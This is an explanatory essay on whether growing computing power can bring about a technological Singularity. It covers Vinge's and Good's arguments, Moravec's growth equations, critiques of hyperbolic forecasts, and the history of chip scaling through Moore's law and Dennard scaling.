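# Whether growing computing power is enough to bring about a technological Singularity

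## The question and the argument behind it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical future time when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and progress becomes too fast for earlier models to predict. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the term in 1983, but the idea is older. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about ever faster progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), credits the term's wider use to a 1993 paper by Vinge and to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

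People who expect a Singularity often give the growth of computing power as their reason. Computers have grown more powerful at a fast and fairly steady rate for decades. They argue that if this growth continues, machines must overtake the human brain, and a Singularity will follow.

In "Tearing Toward the Spike" (2000), the Australian science-fiction writer and critic Damien Broderick asked what would drive technology toward a Singularity, which he called "the Spike" after the shape that progress would make on a graph. He named seven lines of development that would interact, and he warned against relying on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval. He held that Moore's law describes what chipmakers have done and cannot foretell what they will do. This warning applies to the best-known case for a Singularity, which based its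 date largely on the record of hardware progress.

### Vinge's argument from hardware

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four routes to an intelligence greater than human. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up in the same sense. People might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the natural human intellect. Vinge thought the first three routes depended largely on better hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for several decades. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because of that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying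 he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

He did not think that better hardware would be enough by itself. He wrote that it is probably foolish to expect a machine equal to a human without hardware as powerful as a brain. But the software would probably take many false starts and much experimentation, so he expected self-aware machines only after hardware had gone substantially past the brain. The hardware trend therefore gives a rough earliest date for his range. The latest date also requires a guess about how long programmers will take once they have the machines, which can't be calculated from trends in chip performance.

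Even the earliest date depends on how much computing a brain does, and nobody knew. Vinge reports on a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in 1992. Some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, so the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about twenty years to make up and a factor of ten billion about sixty-six. As long as the doubling continues, a ten-million-fold disagreement about the brain therefore moves the date by less than half a century.

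Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If the brain is as powerful as the highest estimates imply, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the complicated design work needed to keep improving it. The world would have some very powerful computers, but none would ever wake up. He doubted, too, that speed alone amounts to a higher intelligence. A dog's mind running at enormous speed, he suggested, might live through a thousand years of dog life without having one human insight.

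The argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine would set off runaway improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that both Vinge and Chalmers quote, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, he wrote, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. His argument starts from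 a machine that already exists and has no premise about how fast computers improve, so anyone who wants to get from growing computing power to an intelligence explosion has to show that this growth would produce an ultraintelligent machine.

### Three meanings of the word

Writers use the term "Singularity" to mean different things. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg lists nine meanings and finds three main groups among them.

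*Accelerating change* is exponential or faster growth in technology, accompanied by changes in the economy and society. Kurzweil is its best-known advocate, and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* he traces such growth back to the beginning of evolution on Earth. A *prediction horizon* is a point beyond which nobody can foresee events, either because change is too fast or because minds greater than ours are causing it. Sandberg names Vinge as its proponent. An *intelligence explosion* is Good's loop, in which smarter systems produce still smarter ones. Sandberg also lists progress that becomes infinite at a finite date, which he says few people, if any, find plausible.

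The hardware argument needs to establish that an intelligence explosion will occur. Accelerating change would be too weak a conclusion, because computers that kept doubling in power for another fifty years would meet that description even if no machine ever designed anything. A prediction horizon results from greater minds appearing, so it cannot explain how they appear. Acceleration is also not strictly required for machines to overtake humans, which would be momentous even without runaway growth. Sandberg describes a simple model in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line and passes human intelligence, which stays constant.

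The evidence for the argument, though, comes from accelerating change, a smooth curve that forecasters can extend. On the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out a problem with mixing the two ideas. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what 2099 will be like assumes that progress keeps to its old timetable after the event that should break it. Progress would outpace the curve if the explosion happened, and the curve would also be useless if greater minds made the future unpredictable. The objection does not apply to forecasts that stop at the first such machine, as Vinge's date range did.

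### What the doubling measures

Computing power is the number of calculations that a machine, or all machines together, can do in a given time. These calculations are usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A machine that does a million billion FLOP every second does about 86 billion billion in a day.

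Price-performance is computing power per dollar. A buyer's total computing power is price-performance multiplied by spending, so it can double either because price-performance doubles or because the buyer spends twice as much on chips that have not improved.

Moore's law measures neither of these directly. Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, was asking how many components a chip should hold to minimize the manufacturing cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip over more of them, but beyond some number, so many chips come out faulty that the cost per working component rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the cheapest number at 50 components. It had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He called the rate over the longer term "a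 bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years.

Moore based his projection on five data points, for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The projection held, and in 1975 he lowered the future rate from one doubling every year to one every two years. Over ten years, that change reduces growth from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

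### The argument in five steps

In *Why early singularities are softer*, an account of a talk he gave with the researcher Carl Shulman, Sandberg (2010) set out what they called the "hardware argument". It has three premises: Moore's law will give us cheap human-level processors by, say, 2040; these will lead to human-level AI within thirty years; and human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion. The conclusion is that there will be an explosion by 2070. In the abstract of the paper behind the talk, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) give a quicker version, which allows two decades for the software and puts human-level AI before 2060. They attribute versions of the argument to Moravec, Vinge and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff.

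Three premises are enough for logic, but they pack several separate claims together. Spread out, the argument has five steps:

1. The doubling continues. A dollar goes on buying twice as much computing power at roughly steady intervals.
2. Somebody can buy and run enough of it. The money, the chips and the electricity are there to assemble as much computing as the task demands.
3. More computing gives more ability. Machines with more computing behind them can do more of what human minds do, and eventually all of it.
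4. Able machines speed up research, including research into better machines.
5. The speed-up feeds on itself. Each round of faster research produces machines that quicken the following round by at least as much.

A person can accept any of these and doubt the one after it. Computing might keep getting cheaper while the amount needed stays out of anyone's reach. Or it might be cheap and plentiful, but no one has the ideas needed to turn it into ability. Critics usually attack this step from computing to ability. Sandberg names Chalmers among them, with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. As he puts their complaint, having amazing hardware does not mean we know how to run an AI on it.

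Another difficulty is that greater ability may not make research much faster, because some work has to happen in order. A scientist cannot plan the next experiment before seeing the result of the last one. Sandberg doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten. A large population of machine researchers might face the same limit.

The loop needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers how this might fail. If a gain of 10 per cent in one generation led to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the feedback loop would still operate and every generation would improve on its parent, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

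Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who defend the intelligence explosion, warn that a story made of many probable steps can be improbable as a whole. If each of the five steps in this argument had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the evidence for some steps is far better than for others.

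### Necessary, sufficient, and a guide to dates

The claim that computing power will bring about a Singularity can mean three things. The first is that computing is necessary, so no Singularity will happen without a great deal of it. The second is that computing is sufficient, so enough of it will bring about a Singularity whatever else happens. The third is that we can use the growth of computing to predict when a Singularity will happen. Rocket fuel, for example, is necessary for a launch but far from sufficient, and we can predict the launch date from when the tank will be full only if everything else is ready first.

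Hardly any well-known advocates have claimed that computing power alone is enough. Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" in his 2005 book, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reproduces, and he thought the software of intelligence "even more critical". Shulman and Sandberg's version of the argument is also conditional, holding that, given cheap hardware, programmers will probably find the software within a couple of decades. The dispute is mostly over how likely this is. People will treat hardware as sufficient for practical purposes if they think abundant computing makes the software easy to find, but not if they think the software depends on rare ideas, however fast chips improve.

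Growing computing power may not be necessary for a Singularity, because a large existing stock of computers might suffice. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes a case in which AI-driven improvements in software are enough by themselves to make progress accelerate. This would require many computers, but their chips would not have to improve. Muehlhauser and Salamon also make their case without assuming that Moore's law continues. On this view, the later steps of the argument would still hold if Moore's law ended tomorrow, provided that the world had already built enough computers.

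Chalmers thought in 2010 that hardware trends were a poor way to predict when human-level AI would arrive, because the biggest bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Later evidence could overturn that judgement about the state of the field. His reasoning would still hold, because a trend in one ingredient can predict the date only if the other ingredients are ready or keep pace with it.

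The amount of hardware available could greatly affect what happens after human-level AI arrives, even where it can't be used to predict when that will be. Shulman and Sandberg argue that if the software comes early, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing its builders can afford. Few copies can run, so the supply of hardware will at first limit the speed of the intelligence explosion. If the software comes late, there will be far more computing than one such AI needs, which they call a "hardware overhang". The builders could then run a great many copies at once, or much faster ones, and the explosion might be sudden. So anyone who expects the software to take a long time has reason to expect a more abrupt Singularity when it comes.

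## Why exponential growth alone never reaches a singular point

A quantity that doubles at a fixed interval becomes very large but stays finite in every year, however distant. If computing power doubles every two years, it doubles 20 times in 40 years and ends up about a million times greater. After 80 years it is about a trillion times greater. It grows by the same 41 per cent every year, so no year on the curve is special.

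In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value. Growth can reach one at a finite date only if the doublings come faster and faster.

### When doubling times shrink

If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take only 4 years in total, so the quantity passes every finite level before the fourth year ends.

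The doubling time does not have to shrink that fast. If the first doubling takes 2 years and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the series ends after 20 years. In general, it ends after the length of the first doubling divided by the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last, here 2 years divided by 0.1. If each doubling instead takes 1.1 times as long as the last, the growth rate keeps falling, but growth never stops.

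| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow a million-fold | When the formula becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years, less two minutes | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 17.6 years | 20 years |
| 0.99 | 36.4 years | 200 years |
| 1 | 40 years | never |
| 1.1 | 115 years | never |

Growth in the top three rows is hyperbolic, meaning that the doubling time shrinks fast enough that the formula becomes infinite at a finite date. Steady doubling, in the fourth row, is exponential. With rough data, it would be hard to tell a ratio of 0.99 from steady doubling even after several decades, although only the 0.99 curve becomes infinite at a finite date.

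These curves are awkward to forecast with because the starting level has no effect on the end date. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a model of when AI systems would outdo human programmers at AI research. The model projected the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Its forecasters gave roughly 40 per cent of the weight to a curve whose first doubling took 4.5 months and whose later doublings each took 10 per cent less time than the last. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, pointed out that such a curve becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. Even a time horizon that began at one nanosecond would pass a trillion years within those 45 months. For the year 2030, the formula gives a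 negative number with an imaginary part.

titotal accepted that such a curve might still serve as an approximation over a short period, and the model did switch to another method once the time horizon was long enough. The more serious complaint was that the forecasters had given little evidence for the 10 per cent figure and had treated it as certain. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they agreed that the model had important limitations and some outright errors. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic had found moved one forecaster's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

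### Moravec's equations

Doubling times might shrink if the thing that is growing also helps to produce its own growth. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, built a very small model of how computers could do this. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and chose his units so that no constants were needed. He assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor:

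V = exp(W)

Here exp(W) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power W. One unit of knowledge makes computers 2.7 times faster, two units 7.4 times and three units 20 times.

In what Moravec calls the old days, a roughly constant number of people added knowledge at a steady pace without help from machines. Knowledge then rises by one unit per unit of time, which he writes as dW/dt = 1. So W = t and V = exp(t), an ordinary Moore's law. In this model, steady human work alone produces exponential growth in speed.

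Now let computers do all the work, adding knowledge in proportion to their speed, so that dW/dt = V. Because V is exp(W), this can be rearranged as dW/exp(W) = dt. Integrating both sides gives −exp(−W) = t, if time is counted from the right moment, and therefore:

V = −1/t

Time here is negative and runs up to zero. Speed is 0.1 at t = −10, 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1, 100 at t = −0.01 and infinite at t = 0. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so this is the same curve as the top row of the table. Moravec says speed rises very slowly at first, and around t = −1 an observer might mistake the curve for an exponential.

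He thought a mixture of the two cases was most realistic. People keep working at a steady pace while computers add a growing share, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), which is almost identical to exp(t) long before t = 0 and to −1/t close to it.

Suppose, on the mixed curve, that people working alone would double computer speed every two years. Fourteen years before the date when the curve reaches infinity, computers would be less than 1 per cent faster than under ordinary Moore's law. They would be about 5 per cent faster nine years before that date and a little over 50 per cent faster three years before it. The computers' contribution to knowledge would equal the people's only two years before it. Until very late, chip speeds would look like plain exponential growth whether Moravec's model were true or false, so a long record of steady doubling is poor evidence either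 way.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Moravec called the assumption V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". He had based it on independent inventions multiplying one another's effects. A better sorting method might halve the calculations needed for a result, a better processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a new type of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would give an eightfold improvement. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge may take more and more computing.

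So he weakened the assumption to see when the singularity would disappear. It remained when he replaced W with its square root, or even its fourth root, inside the exponential. It disappeared when speed was equal to knowledge, V = W, which gives ordinary exponential growth. It returned when speed was the square of knowledge, V = W². Speed could follow this rule if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. In that case W = tan(t), which becomes infinite when t reaches about 1.57. He could not solve the cases between V = W and V = W².

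Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a way to deal with them. He used a single quantity x that feeds its own growth:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

If dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n) and x = 1 at t = 0, the solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. The singularity is at t = 1 for an exponent of 2, t = 10 for an exponent of 1.1, and t = 100 for an exponent of 1.01. It comes later as the exponent falls towards 1, but it disappears only when the exponent reaches 1 and the solution becomes e^t, which is finite at every time t.

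The exponent measures how the yearly gain responds to the size of the stock. If it is 1, doubling the stock doubles the yearly gain, so percentage growth stays the same. If it is above 1, doubling the stock more than doubles the gain, so each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, if each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the exponent is about 1.15. If the exponent is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, as in the bottom row of the table.

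Kurzweil doubted that the exponent could be above 1. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he said this was difficult to justify "on theoretical grounds" and proposed a weaker kind of feedback. He argued that when the number of people on the internet doubles, the network serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. The total value of a network of n people is then n × log n, rather than the n² given by Metcalfe's law.

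Moravec's 2003 note solves an equation of this kind, dx/dt = x(1 + log x). The solution is a double exponential, exp(exp(t) − 1), which equals about 6 at t = 1, about 600 at t = 2 and about 190 million at t = 3, and is finite at every date. Its doubling times shrink toward zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. In the long run they shrink like the terms of the series 2 + 1 + 2/3 + 1/2 + 2/5 + …, whose sum eventually exceeds any number. However, a small change to Moravec's equation, squaring the logarithm, brings the singularity back.

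Kurzweil thought that historical data might justify a double exponential, but he tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely. Sandberg found a weakness in Kurzweil's model, which gets its double exponential by assuming that the resources spent on computing grow exponentially regardless of what happens to knowledge. If more knowledge also brought in more resources, for example by enlarging the economy that pays for computers, the equations would again become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's model leaves out this feedback, even though he believes, under his own law of accelerating returns, that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more effective.

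These equations show what follows from a given strength of feedback, but not how strong the feedback is. The economist Robin Hanson raised this question in a 1998 debate he organized, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the processors involved, and replied that Vinge's dates needed some account of "just how rapidly" it does so. Researchers have since tried to measure the returns to research for computing and software.

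### Benford's resistive term

Thirteen of the invited people sent comments, including Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer. He objected that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term" (quoted in full in Nielsen, 1998, *Singularity*), and added that there are always such terms. In physics, a resistive term is a part of an equation that works against the motion, as friction does.

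Whether a loss prevents a singularity depends on the kind of loss. In Moravec's equation with an exponent of 2, dx/dt = x², a quantity that starts at 1 becomes infinite at t = 1. Subtracting a loss proportional to x, such as wear or upkeep, gives dx/dt = x² − x/2, and the quantity still becomes infinite, at t = 1.39. As x increases, x² grows faster than any fixed multiple of x, so a loss of this kind can prevent the singularity only if it is large enough to stop growth at the start. Sandberg describes a model of city growth with the same property. Upkeep costs rise in proportion to a city's size, but if larger cities are sufficiently more productive per head, the size given by the formula still becomes infinite, as long as resources last.

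A ceiling does remove the singularity:

dx/dt = x²(1 − x/K)

K is the highest level that x can reach. While x is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth follows the old curve. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth stops, which produces an S-curve. Under the laws of physics, some ceiling must exist. Sandberg notes that, because nothing travels faster than light, the reachable volume of space grows only with the cube of time, so even exponential growth in resource use must eventually slow. A one-kilogram computer one metre across could store at most about 10^43 bits. That is about a hundred doublings above a one-terabyte disk, or 200 years of growth at one doubling every two years.

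Benford is therefore right that the quantity never becomes infinite, but the same resistive term can allow either an upheaval or a modest improvement, depending on the ceiling, K. If the first doubling takes about two years, as in the top row of the table, and K is a million, the quantity reaches half a million about 25 minutes after the formula without a ceiling would have become infinite. If K is 10 instead, it reaches 5 shortly after the fourth year and then levels off.

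Benford also raised the practical objection that "nothing works perfectly", and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to break away from the rest of humanity. Most people would take no part, and those who did would still have to protect themselves from everyone else. Michael Nielsen, then a physicist at Caltech, found this objection "rather questionable" without more evidence. He replied that a superintelligence might get around such interruptions, and that they might only be temporary. Most of Benford's examples are temporary, and a temporary interruption delays the outcome by about as long as it lasts, whereas a limit that tightens as growth proceeds can stop it altogether.

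### A Singularity without infinity

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues in the center's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a literal singularity would require the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero. He knows of no theoretical basis for expecting this, and adds that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially.

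Moravec's equations provide a theoretical basis only for someone who already accepts that the feedback is strong enough. The historical claim is also open to dispute. In a comment on Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over a longer period almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. Population growth rose from about 0.001 per cent a year to about 1 per cent, though since about 1970 population has fallen below the hyperbolic curve that once fitted it. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't keep rising for ever, but he thought the important question was whether they could reach 10 or even 100 per cent a year, because most people would call that a singularity.

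Vinge's own claim could be true even if every quantity stays finite, so Benford's and Felten's arguments do not refute it. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced the claim to two points during the debate. He argued that superhuman intelligence seems a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

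Kurzweil took the same position in reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the approaching singularity is an illusion. On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve seems to rise straight up near the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. If the graph is redrawn ten years later, the part that looked vertical looks flat, and the curve seems to rise straight up near the new edge. Kelly suggests that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

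Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere. But he said that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past, not to a point of infinity. He also argued that equal doublings can have very different effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and those three doublings changed the world far more.

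Kelly's point is a valid objection to reading a date off the shape of the curve. It also counts against the image behind Broderick's name for the event, because an exponential looks like a spike only when the graph is scaled to its latest values. The objection doesn't apply to Kurzweil's example, in which the later doublings mattered more because of how many people they connected. Exponential growth in computing power could likewise lead to a momentous event by crossing a threshold, such as the amount needed to run a machine as able as a person. But the growth curve can't show where that threshold lies, or whether there is one.

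### Faster minds and better minds

Crossing that threshold could start two kinds of runaway growth, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, machines as able as human engineers design faster processors, then run on those processors and design the next ones sooner. Solomonoff set out the argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once the designers are machines, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the whole series takes four years.

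Solomonoff's model, which Sandberg summarizes, also includes spending. Money spent on AI buys more machine researchers, which makes the price of computing fall faster. If the machines start with near-human ability and price-performance initially doubles every four years, the model becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over 21, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

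Chalmers points out that an intelligence explosion, which is Good's loop, and a speed explosion could each happen without the other. If every generation of machines were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last but still took two years to produce, intelligence would rise exponentially, nearly sevenfold in 40 years, with no singular date. Processors could also become a million times faster while the minds running on them remained no more intelligent than the first. If each generation were both 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast, it would produce its successor in half the time, so there would be infinitely many generations within four years, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level.

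Chalmers does not expect speed or intelligence to become literally infinite, since both are subject to physical limits. He argues that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, so both could still go far beyond the human level in a fairly short time. He uses "singularity" for Good's loop, in which machines design more intelligent machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Like Vinge, he distinguishes speed from intelligence, so growth in computing power contributes directly only to a speed explosion. An intelligence explosion also requires the designers to keep finding better designs for minds.

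Even the speed explosion assumes that every part of the work speeds up along with the designers. Suppose each new generation of chips also takes six months to make in a factory, however fast the designers think. Every doubling then takes at least six months, and the growth settles down to an ordinary exponential with two doublings a year. There is no longer a date at which speed becomes infinite, although computers would still become a million times faster in about 14 years.

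## How chips were made to double in power

In Moravec's equation for the old days, constant human effort doubles computer speed at regular intervals. The chip industry achieved regular doubling, but not with constant effort. Each generation of chips needed more expensive factories than the last, and more than once engineers exhausted the method they had relied on for gains and had to find another.

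### What Moore counted

Moore's law was originally about cost, specifically the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965. This depended on making fewer faulty chips. He knew of no physical law that prevented manufacturers from making every chip work, and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed."

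In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that many customers in 1965 still wanted to buy single transistors and design their own circuits. He was trying to persuade them that integrated circuits had a future, and he did not expect his estimate to be precise. He also explained that a claim about the cheapest chip became a claim about the most complex one because costs rose so steeply beyond the cheapest size that nobody would sell a chip much more complex.

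Ten years later, Moore (1975) examined where the growth had come from in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He started from the first planar transistor of 1959, a single component made by the process that chipmakers later used for whole circuits. Since then, the number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold, or 16 doublings. Chips had become 20 times larger, which accounts for a little over four of those doublings. Finer lines had packed components 32 times more densely, which adds five more. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100, nearly seven doublings, to better circuit and device design, which he called "cleverness".

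Much of the cleverness had gone into steadily reducing the area that early chips lost to wiring and to the gaps that isolate components from one another. In the newest chip on Moore's graph, a type of memory called a charge-coupled device, the components had almost nothing between them. Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Further gains would have to come from larger chips and finer lines, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

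The rate slowed immediately, although Moore had predicted five more years of annual doubling. He had expected those years because he knew that Intel, which he had co-founded, was about to announce larger charge-coupled memories. Intel never sold them, because stray particles from the packaging material corrupted the stored data. In 1995 Moore noted that he would have done better to trust his own analysis. Larger chips and finer lines had together given a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or one doubling every 1.7 years, and the industry had stayed close to that rate ever since.

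### Why smaller transistors were better transistors

A transistor is a switch controlled by voltage, and it gives off a little heat each time it switches. If engineers kept adding transistors to a chip without reducing the heat from each one, the chip would eventually melt. For this reason, The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) calls Dennard scaling necessary for Moore's law but not sufficient.

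Dennard scaling is named after Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how a transistor's other properties should change as it shrinks. If engineers divide all its dimensions and its voltage by k, the current through it also falls by a factor of k. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses 1/k² as much power. It also takes up 1/k² as much area, so a chip of the same size can hold k² times as many transistors without giving off more heat.

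Each transistor also switches k times faster. From one generation to the next, k was usually about 1.4, which halves the area of a transistor. A new chip of the same size then had twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, so it did about 2.8 times as much switching for the same power. Moore called this an exception to Murphy's law: "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously."

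Engineers used the rules to set their targets. Bohr (2007) writes in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* that the rules "became a roadmap for the semiconductor industry". New generations of chips arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, and later every two.

*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, recounts that chipmakers did not follow the rules exactly. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, they kept the supply at 5 volts so that new chips would work with existing equipment. They limited the heat by switching to a type of circuit called CMOS, which used roughly a tenth of the power. They began to lower the voltage in step with size only after that. Designers also doubled the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, with every generation, while shrinking alone would have multiplied it by about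 1.4. Heat per unit area rose thirtyfold, which used up much of chipmakers' capacity to deal with heat.

### When the voltage stopped falling

The supply voltage could not keep falling because a transistor never switches off completely. A small current still leaks through, and its size depends on the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. A lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold if the transistor is to stay fast, but leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. By Horowitz and colleagues' figures, lowering the threshold by 0.16 volts multiplies the leakage about a hundredfold. The rate of this increase depends on the heat energy of the electrons, and therefore on temperature, rather than on the size of the transistor.

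Supply voltage fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per thousandth of a millimetre, until the generation of chips with features of 130 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), for which the ratio gives 1.3 volts. At that ratio, features a tenth as large would have needed 0.13 volts, which is below the thresholds of 0.18 to 0.32 volts that Horowitz and colleagues calculated as best for the transistors of the time. After the 130-nanometre generation, the voltage fell slowly or not at all.

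Dennard helped to revise the rules in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), which projected the effects of further shrinking at a constant supply voltage. The main loss is a smaller reduction in the energy each switching uses. That energy is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage. Under the old rules, capacitance and voltage both fall by a factor of k, about 1.4 per generation, so the energy falls by k³, or about 2.8. With a constant voltage, the energy falls only by k. For the same heat, a new generation can therefore do about 1.4 times as much switching as the last one, rather than 2.8 times as much.

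Clock speeds rose from about 5 million steps a second in the IBM personal computer of 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000, and soon levelled off at around 3.5 billion. The number of transistors kept growing, so from the mid-2000s manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on one chip.

Two cores do twice the work of one only if a program has work for both. According to Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, a program can never run more than ten times faster if a tenth of it has to run in sequence, however many cores it has. Cores also give off heat, so manufacturers had to design chips that slow down or switch off some of their cores to avoid overheating. General-purpose processors got about 52 per cent faster each year in the late 1980s and the 1990s, but only about 3 per cent faster each year by the late 2010s, a rate at which speed takes more than 20 years to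 double.

### Giving up generality and precision

Some work does divide easily among processors. To draw an image, a computer performs the same operations on millions of points, so it uses a graphics chip (GPU), whose many small processors handle different points at once. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, suit these chips because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which can also be divided this way.

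A chip built for one kind of work can also leave out circuits that a general-purpose processor needs. An ordinary processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early, then discards the work if the prediction was wrong. In one set of tests, an Intel processor discarded 19 per cent of instructions on average in this way. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for running neural networks that the company has used since 2015, has 65,536 small multipliers working in step. They follow a fixed pattern, so the chip does not need to predict what comes next.

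Engineers also made chips faster by having them work with shorter numbers. A standard 32-bit number is accurate to about seven significant digits, but neural networks often work well with fewer. Operations on shorter numbers need less circuitry, so a chip can do more of them per second. This makes chips of different ages hard to compare, so Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures every chip at 32 bits and notes that newer ones also offer faster, less precise formats.

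Shortening the numbers, like the cleverness that Moore saw running out in 1975, gives large gains but has a limit, since 32 bits can be halved only five times before reaching a single bit. Specialization is also limited, because a chip that already spends most of its area and power on useful multiplications has little waste left to remove. While they last, the gains from both can look like part of a smooth exponential curve.

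### What still doubles

Transistor density has lagged behind Moore's law, which predicts a doubling every two years, since around 2000. Density kept rising, but more slowly, and by 2018 Intel's microprocessors were about 15-fold short of the predicted level, a delay of nearly eight years.

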